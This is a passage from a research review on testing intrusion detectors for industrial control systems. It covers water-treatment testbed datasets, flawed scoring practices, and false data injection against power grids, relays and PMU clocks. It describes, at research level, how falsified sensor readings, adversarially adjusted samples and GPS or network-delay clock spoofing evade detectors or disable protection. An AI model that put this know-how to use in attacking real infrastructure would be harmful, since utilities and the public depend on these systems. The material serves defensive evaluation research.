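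The datasets also differ in how attacks change the readings. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, divided SWaT, WADI and HAI into windows of 60 readings and measured behaviours such as drift, sudden jumps and repetition. In HAI, attack windows had larger jumps than normal ones. In SWaT, readings were much steadier during attacks, and the median jump score fell from 0.216 in normal windows to 0.032 in attack windows. The long filtration attack may explain much of this, because readings change little when the process is stopped. A detector that does well on SWaT by flagging unusually steady readings might do worse on HAI.

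Kampourakis and colleagues also trained a random forest to distinguish attack windows from normal ones in SWaT, and it reached an average F1 of 85%. When it also had to name the dominant behaviour in each attack window, the score fell to 38%. They caution that the second task is harder and uses approximate labels, so the drop doesn't prove that the first score hid missed attacks. But an operator would want to know which behaviour is occurring, since a sudden pressure spike may call for an immediate shutdown and a slow sensor drift for recalibration.

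The most serious gap for research on verification is the lack of true values for falsified sensor readings. Kravchik and colleagues wanted to reuse SWaT's sensor attacks, but the data contained only the false readings, so they had to simulate the attacks on normal recordings. The altered sensors are listed in the attack descriptions, so a researcher can test whether a method identifies a false reading but cannot measure how far that reading was from the true value.

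### 117,960 attacks from 36

Designing attacks by hand is slow because someone has to understand how the stages of a plant interact. Umer and colleagues used the 36 SWaT attacks to generate many more through association rule mining, which finds combinations of values that often occur together and turns them into rules of the form "if X, then Y".

The program selects which rules to keep by their support and confidence. Support is the share of all records that contain a combination, and confidence is the share of records with X that also have Y. If X holds in 200 of 1,000 records and Y also holds in 190 of those, the support for X and Y together is 19% and the confidence is 95%.

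Umer and colleagues reduced 15 sensors and actuators to two states each, such as "open" or "closed", and mined the attack recording for rules. In one rule, water is flowing into a tank and the valve to the next stage is closed, and the attacker then opens the inlet valve. They checked the rules in three steps:

- They removed every rule that also held without exception in normal operation. This eliminated 717,060 of the 835,020 rules and left 117,960.
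- They searched normal recordings for the remaining patterns. The 2015 data contained 3,026 of them, or 2.6%, which are therefore not attacks.
- They launched 24 randomly chosen patterns on the real plant for two to seven minutes each. Nineteen had an effect, such as a rising tank or an overdose of chemicals. Two had no visible effect, and three described what the plant was already doing.

The live test is the best evidence, but it covered only 24 patterns. Three of them were false, a rate of 12.5%, which is well above the 2.6% from the recordings. The share of effective patterns in the full set could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 93%. Many of the 117,960 patterns are also close variants of one another, because they all combine the same 15 devices.

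The method produces many more ways to disturb the process, but it doesn't add the missing concealment attacks, in which a second set of readings hides the disturbance from a detector.

### Attack types left out of training

Researchers usually test a supervised detector on the same kinds of attack that it learned from. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) instead tested three published detectors on kinds of attack that were new to them. They used 274,628 network packets from a small gas pipeline testbed, with 35 types of attack in seven categories. They trained each detector on all the categories except one, then measured its recall on the missing one.

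| Category left out | Detector | Recall with full training | Recall when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that change settings | Random forest | 97.8% | 2.2% |
| Commands that change device states | BLSTM neural network | 90.3% | 6.3% |

The random forest and the BLSTM still caught practically all messages with malicious function codes, which specify the kind of operation a device should perform. These attacks resembled others in the training data that also used codes absent from normal traffic. The third detector, a support vector machine, caught only 54% of the messages with malicious function codes.

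Three attack types in the same category sent random false pressure readings. Two used impossible values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors recognised them without having trained on them. The third mostly used values in the normal range, such as 7.52, and recall on it dropped sharply for all three detectors when they had not trained on that particular attack.

Kus and colleagues conclude that the detectors had mostly learned the signatures of known attacks. Precision changed by at most 1.6 percentage points, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the loss. The study covers one dataset and three detectors, partly because the researchers couldn't obtain or reproduce four others. Its findings don't apply directly to detectors trained only on normal data, which have no attack signatures to learn. Kus and colleagues note that such detectors generally detect fewer attacks and raise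 more false alarms.

Later studies of ordinary computer networks found similar results, although they changed the network instead of leaving out an attack type. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, found a significant gap when they moved between two public traffic datasets. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reported that models performed poorly even on datasets closely related to their training data.

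### Shifts between training and test data

A plant can change between the training and test periods without any attack. In SWaT, the chemical analysers' average readings drifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings, and *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* excluded these analysers from training. *CANDI* (2026) also shows shifts in SWaT's test data. A standard statistical test found no evidence that the readings vary around a stable level (p = 0.83).

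Such a shift can make a detector look perfect if a paper reports only the number of attacks detected. For example, a detector might raise an alarm whenever a reading is more than 3 standard deviations from its training average. If the sensor drifts by 18 standard deviations before the test, the detector flags every sample, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 100%. Since 12% of SWaT's test samples are attacks, its precision is 12%.

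Removing the drifting sensors prevents these false alarms, but the detector then can't flag false readings from them. In SWaT, these sensors include the pH meters that guide chemical dosing.

Researchers can also hide a shift by accident if they shuffle all the records and divide them at random. The training data then include seconds from the test days, so the detector learns the drifted readings as normal and trains on parts of the same attacks it is tested on. The resulting score is too high, because a utility can't train its detector on future data. Müller, Ziras and Heussen (2022), in *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems*, found this fault in several earlier studies and avoided it by keeping all of each attack in either the training or the test data.

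### When one alarm counts for a whole attack

Evaluators must also decide when an attack starts and ends. The 12-minute tank attack on SWaT disturbed the water level for nearly two hours. Other attacks take effect only after a delay, and a detector that raises no alarm during that delay may still warn the operator in time.

Many studies use point adjustment, which counts every sample of an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. It still counts false alarms one by one.

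Suppose a recording lasts 100,000 seconds and contains ten attacks of 600 seconds each. A useless detector flags 1% of all seconds at random, which means about 60 attack seconds and 940 normal ones. Its recall is 1%, its precision 6% and its F1 score 0.02. But the chance that at least one of its flags falls within a given attack is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ = 99.8%

After point adjustment, nearly all 6,000 attack seconds count as detected. Recall rises to almost 100%, precision to 86% and F1 to 0.93, although the detector hasn't analysed any data.

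In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), a random detector also reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.96 on real recordings from WADI while flagging only 0.17% of the time points. It outscored the study's best non-random detector on both SWaT and WADI.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes stricter rules, such as requiring an alarm within the first few time steps of an attack or requiring the detector to flag a minimum share of it. The paper recommends the composite F-score when any warning during an attack is enough. This score calculates recall over whole attacks but precision over individual samples, so the random detector in the example would score 0.11.

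Some of the replacement scores can also be unreliable when researchers report only the best of several runs. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested random detectors on six general benchmarks, none of them a water dataset. With a single run, no replacement score easily made a random detector look good. When Lyu kept the best of several random runs, scores based on the ROC curve became unreliable after about 9 to 11 runs, and affiliation-F1 became unreliable after only three. Scores based on precision and recall mostly remained reliable. A paper should therefore state how many versions of a detector its researchers tried before reporting the best one.

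The choice of score can also change which detector appears best. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work in which rankings changed with the metric, the way settings were handled and the evaluation rules. Their own contamination tests reversed the ranking of several detectors.

### Network and process data together

Müller and colleagues examined whether a detector does better with both network and process data. They used recordings from a water testbed with eight tanks and four PLCs that connected real equipment to a simulation. The events included attackers altering traffic between devices, floods of messages, network scans, leaks and equipment breakdowns. Four classifiers labelled each second as normal, one of three kinds of attack, or a physical fault. The table gives the average F1 across these five classes.

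| Classifier | Network data only | Network and process data |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Support vector machine | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The average gain was 15.5 percentage points. For altered traffic, the support vector machine's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.81. For physical faults, it rose from 0 to 0.62, so process data helped distinguish a leak from an intrusion.

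The 15.5-point gain is less certain than it appears because scans count as one of the five classes in the average, but the test data contained only two seconds of scanning. Better scores on those two seconds account for about 5 of the points. The support vector machine also mislabelled 86 of 1,546 normal seconds, a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which would mean about 200 wrong labels per hour of normal operation. Taking the most common label among the last six seconds raised the average F1 to 0.91 but increased the average delay from 0.75 to 3 seconds.

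The study supports combining the two kinds of data against attackers who don't coordinate their falsifications. No attacker in the recording adapted to the detector, so the study doesn't show how well the combination works when an intruder sends false process values in normal-looking traffic.

### A sound test

Testing whether a detector withstands false data requires several decisions beforehand. For the water tank, the test could work as follows.

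The researchers first state where the attacker is, for example on the link between the PLC and the historian. They then list the readings the attacker can change there, such as the level and the outflow but not the inflow. Without this list, a reader told that "the detector resisted replay" can't tell whether the attacker controlled one sensor or all of them.

A second gauge, with its own cable and recorder, measures the true level. Neither the attacker nor the detector can access the recorder's data, and the researchers use it only for scoring. They need to synchronise the recorder's clock with the historian's, or a harmless delay would look like a false reading. If the defence uses a second gauge, the researchers need a third for scoring.

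Next, they limit false alarms to a number the staff could handle, such as one a week. For a detector that gives one verdict a minute, this is a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. They choose the threshold using normal data recorded after the training period and don't change it once the attacks begin.

A separate team then attacks the tank. The team knows the defence, has a copy of the detector to practise on, and can change its method after a failure, within a fixed time. iTrust runs exercises in which outside participants attack SWaT live, and its *Critical Infrastructure Security Showdown (CISS)* lists network and historian recordings from several of them. A sound test would add the true values to such recordings and repeat each attack. Lamberts and colleagues point out that each of SWaT's attacks occurred only once.

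The researchers score detection and verification separately, in runs where the process is either safe or under attack and the data are either true or false. The results in this table are invented.

| Process | Data | Runs | Detector raised an alarm | Verifier reported false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | True | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked | True | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Safe | False | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Attacked | False | 20 | 2 | 16 |

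The verifier caught 33 of the 40 runs with false data (83%) and wrongly rejected 2 of the 40 with true data. The detector caught 90% of attacks when the data were true but only 10% when they were false. It also raised alarms in 15 of the 20 safe runs with false data. A study that included only the runs with true data (the first two rows) would have reported a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

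## What do tests in power-grid testbeds show?

Power-grid operators often have no time to send someone to check a doubtful reading, as the operator of a water tank can. A protection relay in a substation monitors a line's current and voltage. When the line short-circuits, the relay has to open a circuit breaker before the current damages equipment. According to *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (Cibin, Mulder and colleagues, 2025), protection schemes tolerate a delay of at most 3 milliseconds in the messages that carry these measurements. At 4,000 messages a second, 12 arrive in that time. A detector that analyses one-minute windows can reveal afterwards that a relay acted on false data, but it can't stop the relay from doing so.

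Grid faults also resemble attacks. A short circuit makes the current jump and the voltage collapse, and an intruder who wants a relay to disconnect a healthy line would imitate those changes. Physically plausible readings are therefore no evidence that the grid is free of faults and attacks.

Grids also depend on a shared clock. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the angle of the alternating voltage at its bus. Operators compare angles from distant units, so the units' clocks must agree. On a 50-hertz grid, the voltage completes a 360-degree cycle in 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of 1 millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees. In the three-bus grid, an error of 0.32 milliseconds at bus 3 would change the apparent angle difference between buses 1 and 3 from 0.2 to 0.3 radians, and the line would appear to carry 50% more power than it does.

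*On PMU Data Integrity under GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2020) points out that a false clock shifts every angle that a unit measures by the same amount. The power the unit calculates from its own voltage and current stays correct, because the difference between their angles doesn't change. The error shows up only in a comparison with other units or meters.

### Microgrids, real relays and simulated networks

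The Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC) testbed at iTrust in Singapore is a physical microgrid, a small working power system. It has generation, transmission, microgrid and smart-home stages, and can supply the SWaT and WADI water testbeds. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) gives its capacity as 72 kVA. *SG-ML* (2025) lists three generators, five PLCs and twelve intelligent electronic devices (the digital relays and controllers of a substation). Because the generators are real, researchers can observe what a command based on a false reading does to a machine. But the grid is small, and they can't damage it for an experiment.

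A hardware-in-the-loop testbed connects real devices to a power grid that a computer simulates in real time. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) describes one with commercial substation devices, a remote terminal unit (which reports a site's measurements to the control centre) and a real clock. Such a testbed can show how a commercial relay responds to a false message during a simulated short circuit.

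In co-simulation, one program calculates the power flows while others simulate the communication network. A co-simulation can cover a hundred substations and record the true value of every reading that an attacker falsifies, but the simulated devices do only what their programmers anticipated.

### An early test on altered samples

Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems*, examined whether small changes to grid data make a classifier miss attacks. The data came from a scaled-down power system that Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built with two generators and four relays. Each sample has 116 values from four phasor measurement units and 12 from relay, control-panel and network-alert logs. The dataset contains 55,663 malicious samples and 22,714 benign ones, which include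 natural faults. In one type of attack, false measurements imitate a short circuit.

The researchers trained a random forest and J48, a decision tree. Their attacker is an insider who has the dataset and knows which values the detector uses, but doesn't know which classifier it is. The attacker trains a separate neural network, finds the values that most affect its output, and alters them in the malicious samples.

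The random forest's F1 score fell by 6 percentage points, from 0.61 to 0.55, and J48's fell by 11 points, from 0.60. These published figures supersede those in the 2020 preprint, which reported falls of 16 and 20 points. The preprint was also inconsistent, since it described a 10-point fall, from 0.67 to 0.57, as 16 points.

Both classifiers performed badly even on unaltered data. The published counts imply that they flagged 54% and 56% of malicious samples, and 38% and 42% of benign ones. After the most damaging alterations, they flagged 34% and 27% of malicious samples. Other settings of the same alteration method made attacks easier to detect, with J48 flagging up to 68% of malicious samples. An attacker who couldn't test the alterations on the real detector would not know which settings to choose.

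Anthi and colleagues tried adversarial training by adding 10% of the altered samples to the training data and testing on samples altered with other settings. The random forest improved at every setting, and its F1 score reached 0.76. J48 clearly improved at about 30% of the settings, and its F1 score reached 0.80. But the added samples came from the same malicious records as the test samples, so the classifiers had already trained on close variants of some test samples.

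Many of the altered samples probably could not occur in a real grid. The dataset lists the voltage angle of each of the three phases and the positive-sequence angle, which is calculated from all three. If the phases have equal voltage magnitudes and are 120 degrees apart, shifting phase A by 30 degrees must shift the positive-sequence angle by about 10 degrees. The method can change either angle without changing the other. Anthi and colleagues altered stored samples, not measurements in a working grid, so the experiment shows a weakness in the classifiers but does not show that an attack is feasible.

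### Attackers who respect the grid's equations

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, tested false readings that must fit the grid's equations. They simulated four standard grids of 14 to 300 buses with the DC model and trained a neural network to tell false readings from normal ones. The attacker knew the network and its training data, and adjusted the false readings until they evaded it. The table gives the range of detection rates across the four grids, with 1,000 adjusted samples.

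| Defence | Adjusted samples detected |
|---|---|
| None | 30–40% |
| Adversarial distillation (a second network learns from the first) | 40–48% |
| Adversarial training | 59–64% |
| Padding with zeros | 93–95% |
| Padding with random values | 92–96% |

Padding appends extra numbers to the readings before they enter the network. Riya and colleagues proposed drawing these numbers at random from the usual distributions of the less important readings. Padding with zeros worked about as well, so the randomness contributed little in this test.

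The attacker did not know about the random padding and prepared the false readings for a different input. Riya and colleagues leave tests against attackers who adapt to the padding for future work. Random padding can make the attacker's calculation harder, but it contains no new information about the grid, so it can't raise the limit that total variation distance sets on detection.

An attacker may not need to know anything about the detector. In *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) simulated a 300-bus grid with a year of hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator. They placed sensors at 87 buses and gave the attacker control of 9, 26, 52 or all 87. The attacker could read only those sensors and had no map of the grid.

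The attacker first uses past readings to estimate how power varies with voltage angle and how reactive power varies with voltage. One neural network then generates changes to the readings, while a second learns to tell the changed readings from normal ones. The first network improves until its output looks normal, with a penalty for departing from the estimated relationships.

Ten learned detectors missed 84% of these attacks on average, at thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. Their training data included examples of this kind of attack and seven others. Conventional residual tests missed 83% to 86%. The learned detectors missed more attacks as the attacker controlled more sensors, from 82% with 9 sensors to 88% with 26 and 89% with 52, but they missed only 78% when the attacker controlled all 87.

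Adding the grid's equations to the detectors helped greatly against cruder attacks. One such attack evaded an ordinary graph network 90% of the time but a version with physical consistency checks only 12% of the time. The best detector of this type still missed the new attack 74% of the time. The attack's false readings shifted the estimated demand at individual buses by a total of 22% of the grid's load. For example, if two buses each draw 50 megawatts but are estimated to draw 55 and 45, the errors add up to 10 megawatts, or 10% of the load, even though the estimated total demand is correct.

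### Residuals that are too small

*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, October 2026) found that false readings generated by a neural network can fit the grid's equations too well, so they may still be detectable. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to output the average reading for a given situation, which leaves out most of the random noise of real meters.

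In a grid with 100 more readings than state variables, the sum of squared residuals, scaled by the meters' normal noise, averages 100 in normal operation. An ordinary test with a 5% false-positive rate raises an alarm above 124. If false readings contain only half the usual noise, the sum is about 25 and the test accepts them. A two-sided test with the same false-positive rate rejects them because it raises an alarm below 74 or above 130.

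On simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses, the two-sided test detected up to 99% of three kinds of learned attack, while the ordinary test detected at most 5%. The two-sided test needs no examples of attacks and no new equipment. But Liu, Wu and Liu excluded attackers who adapt to the test, and such an attacker could try adding realistic noise. The test might also fail against the attack by Islam and colleagues, which adds changes to live readings and so keeps their noise.

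### False messages to a real relay

In *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems*, Mishchenko, Oleinikova and Erdődi (2026) tested an industrial relay instead of a learned detector. An amplifier produced real currents and voltages from a simulated power line. A merging unit digitised these signals and sent them to the relay as a stream of sampled values. The relay's output went back to the amplifier, so the researchers could tell whether the relay would have disconnected the line.

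| Falsified input | Relay's response | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements that imitate a short circuit | Disconnects a healthy line | None |
| Normal recordings in place of a real short circuit | Leaves the faulty line connected | None |
| A second stream that contradicts the genuine one | Blocks its protection function | Alarm |
| Conflicting or inadequate time signals | Blocks its protection function | Synchronisation errors |

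In the last two rows, the relay in effect rejects its input as untrustworthy. With a tank, there is time for an inspection after such a result, but a power line is left unprotected. When a real fault occurred while the time signal was corrupted, the relay did not disconnect the line. An intruder can therefore disable protection without getting the relay to accept any false measurement as genuine.

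Mishchenko and colleagues propose a separate signal from the merging unit and confirmation from the relay at the other end of the line. These would let the protection keep working when one path fails, as long as the intruder hasn't compromised the others.

### Catching false messages by their timing

A detector that checks only whether measurements are physically plausible can miss a replay of normal ones, so Cibin and colleagues ignored the measurements and checked when each message arrived. Sampled values carry a counter that restarts every second. At F messages a second, message number c in second i is due at

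i + c/F

At 4,000 messages a second, message 2,000 in second 10 is due at 10.5 seconds. The system learns how far arrival times normally deviate from this schedule and discards messages that deviate too much. It adds about 0.15 milliseconds of delay, well within the 3-millisecond limit.

The researchers used three testbeds, one of them an industrial installation at the Belgian grid operator Elia. An attacker on the network injected false measurements and, after several adjustments, timed them to within 0.18 milliseconds of the expected schedule on a virtual relay. The system blocked at least 98.5% of the false messages on three virtual relays and all of them on a physical one. But the test on the physical relay was easier, because the false messages there were 1 millisecond off schedule.

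To test smaller timing errors, Cibin and colleagues altered recorded arrival times instead of running attacks. The detection method worked well for errors down to about 0.1 milliseconds, but did no better than chance when the false messages matched the expected timing exactly.

A separate part of the system uses an LSTM to detect an intruder who intercepts and alters the genuine stream. In a real test, interception added an average delay of about 0.04 milliseconds. The detection rates of 94% to 98% were measured on recordings with synthetic changes. Neither method would detect a measurement that was already false when the merging unit sent it on schedule.

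### Falsified time

Phasor measurement units usually get their time from GPS, whose civilian signals an attacker can imitate. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on Phasor Measurement Units* (2021) cites a case in which a false signal pushed the apparent angle difference between two buses above 7 degrees, equivalent to a timing error of about 0.4 milliseconds at 50 hertz.

*Undetectable GPS-Spoofing Attack on Time Series Phasor Measurement Unit Data* (2022) describes a slower method, in which the attacker shifts the clock by, for example, 1 microsecond every second. The angle error then grows by only 0.018 degrees a second but reaches 5.4 degrees after five minutes. According to the paper, residual tests on the PMU data would not detect this. A power meter that doesn't use the clock might still reveal the accumulated error, because the angle difference would no longer match the power on the line.

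Many substations distribute time over their own network, and an attacker can shift such clocks without altering any message. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites a demonstration by Barreto and colleagues with a device that only delays messages, so any signatures on them would remain valid. The clocks estimate the network delay by halving a message's round-trip time, which is accurate only if both directions take equally long. If the device adds 1 millisecond in one direction, the clock ends up wrong by 0.5 milliseconds, a phase error of 9 degrees at 50 hertz.

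The earlier timing studies that *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reviews measured effects on clocks, control and perception, not on learned intrusion detectors. Work on learned detection of false PMU data goes back at least to *Fast Sequence Component Analysis for Attack Detection in Synchrophasor Networks* (2015). The researchers trained support vector machines on data from the Bonneville Power Administration, a US grid operator, and used correlations between nearby PMUs to detect replayed signals. The PMU data were real, but they generated the replays themselves.

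### A grid dataset with concealed attacks

Wagner, Bader and colleagues (2025) created the *Sherlock* dataset to fill a gap in the public data. EPIC's dataset includes both network and process data, but its attacks only reconfigure devices, so it can't be used to test whether a detector withstands false readings. Sherlock comes from a co-simulation of three distribution grids, the largest with 118 distribution substations. Its five 12-hour recordings contain 74 attacks. Together they represent 35 days of electricity use, because the simulation runs daily and weekly patterns at 14 times normal speed.

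Some of these are concealment attacks. In "Control & Freeze", the attacker learns the trends in measurements from several sites, then gradually reduces a generator's output while reporting values that continue the old trends. In "Drift Off", the grid is healthy but the reported voltage slowly rises to 37% above normal, which could provoke an operator into a harmful response. The dataset also includes the true state of the grid and traffic from several vantage points, so researchers can measure how far each reading was from the true value and where the discrepancy appeared.

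Wagner and colleagues tested five detectors on the smallest grid. They had to remove measurements that changed greatly because of switching or maintenance, and a real operator couldn't do that in advance.

| Detector | Attacks detected, out of 18 | False alarms | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | 0 | 1, nearly continuous | – |
| Invariant (learned rules) | 0 | 1, nearly continuous | – |
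| Seq2SeqNN (neural network) | 7 | 10 | 150 s |
| SIMPLE (learned limits and distributions) | 16 | 33 | 81 s |
| GeCo | 15 | 94 | 76 s |

SIMPLE must have detected most of the attacks, concealed or not, but it also raised 33 false alarms, all caused by harmless events such as switching. These results don't extend to protection relays, because the simulation leaves them out. The simulation also calculates only steady states and sends most measurements every 10 seconds, so it can't reproduce the first milliseconds of a fault.

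### What real equipment has confirmed

| Finding | Most realistic test |
|---|---|
| False measurements cause a wrong disconnection or hide a fault | Industrial relay |
| Contradictory messages or time signals block protection | Industrial relay |
| Timing reveals injected messages | Industrial relay if 1 ms off schedule, virtual relays at about 0.2 ms |
| Learned detectors miss false readings that fit the grid's equations | Simulation |
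| Unusually small residuals reveal learned false readings | Simulation |
| Some detectors catch most attacks in a dataset that includes concealment | Co-simulation, with measurements removed |

Tests on physical equipment have thus provided much stronger evidence of the harm false inputs can do to a relay than of how learned detectors respond to them. A defence can perform better on physical equipment than in simulation. In Cibin and colleagues' tests, arrival times varied less on the physical relay than on the virtual ones, and the false-positive rate without an attack was 0.005% on the physical relay, compared with 0.07% to 0.35% on the virtual ones. Even so, at 4,000 messages a second, a rate of 0.005% means that one legitimate message is discarded every five seconds.

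A detector that works on one testbed may fail on another. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* applied its models to data from a different physical testbed without retraining them, and the supervised random forest did substantially worse than the models trained only on normal message sequences.

Physical laboratories could narrow the gap between simulations and real grids. *Investigating Man-in-the-Middle-based False Data Injection in a Smart Grid Laboratory Environment* (2021) describes a distribution grid with no simulated equipment. *Data4Cyber* (2026) provides recordings from a laboratory system with solar generation, batteries and controllable loads. Its six attack scenarios include false measurements sent by an intruder who intercepts traffic between devices. Several detectors achieved high recall on these scenarios, but only by raising so many alarms that they would have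 been of little use to an operator.

None of these hardware experiments let an attacker optimise false measurements against a learned detector while real equipment responded to those measurements. The high evasion rates reported by Islam and colleagues and the 99% detection rate reported by Liu, Wu and Liu have not yet been tested this way.
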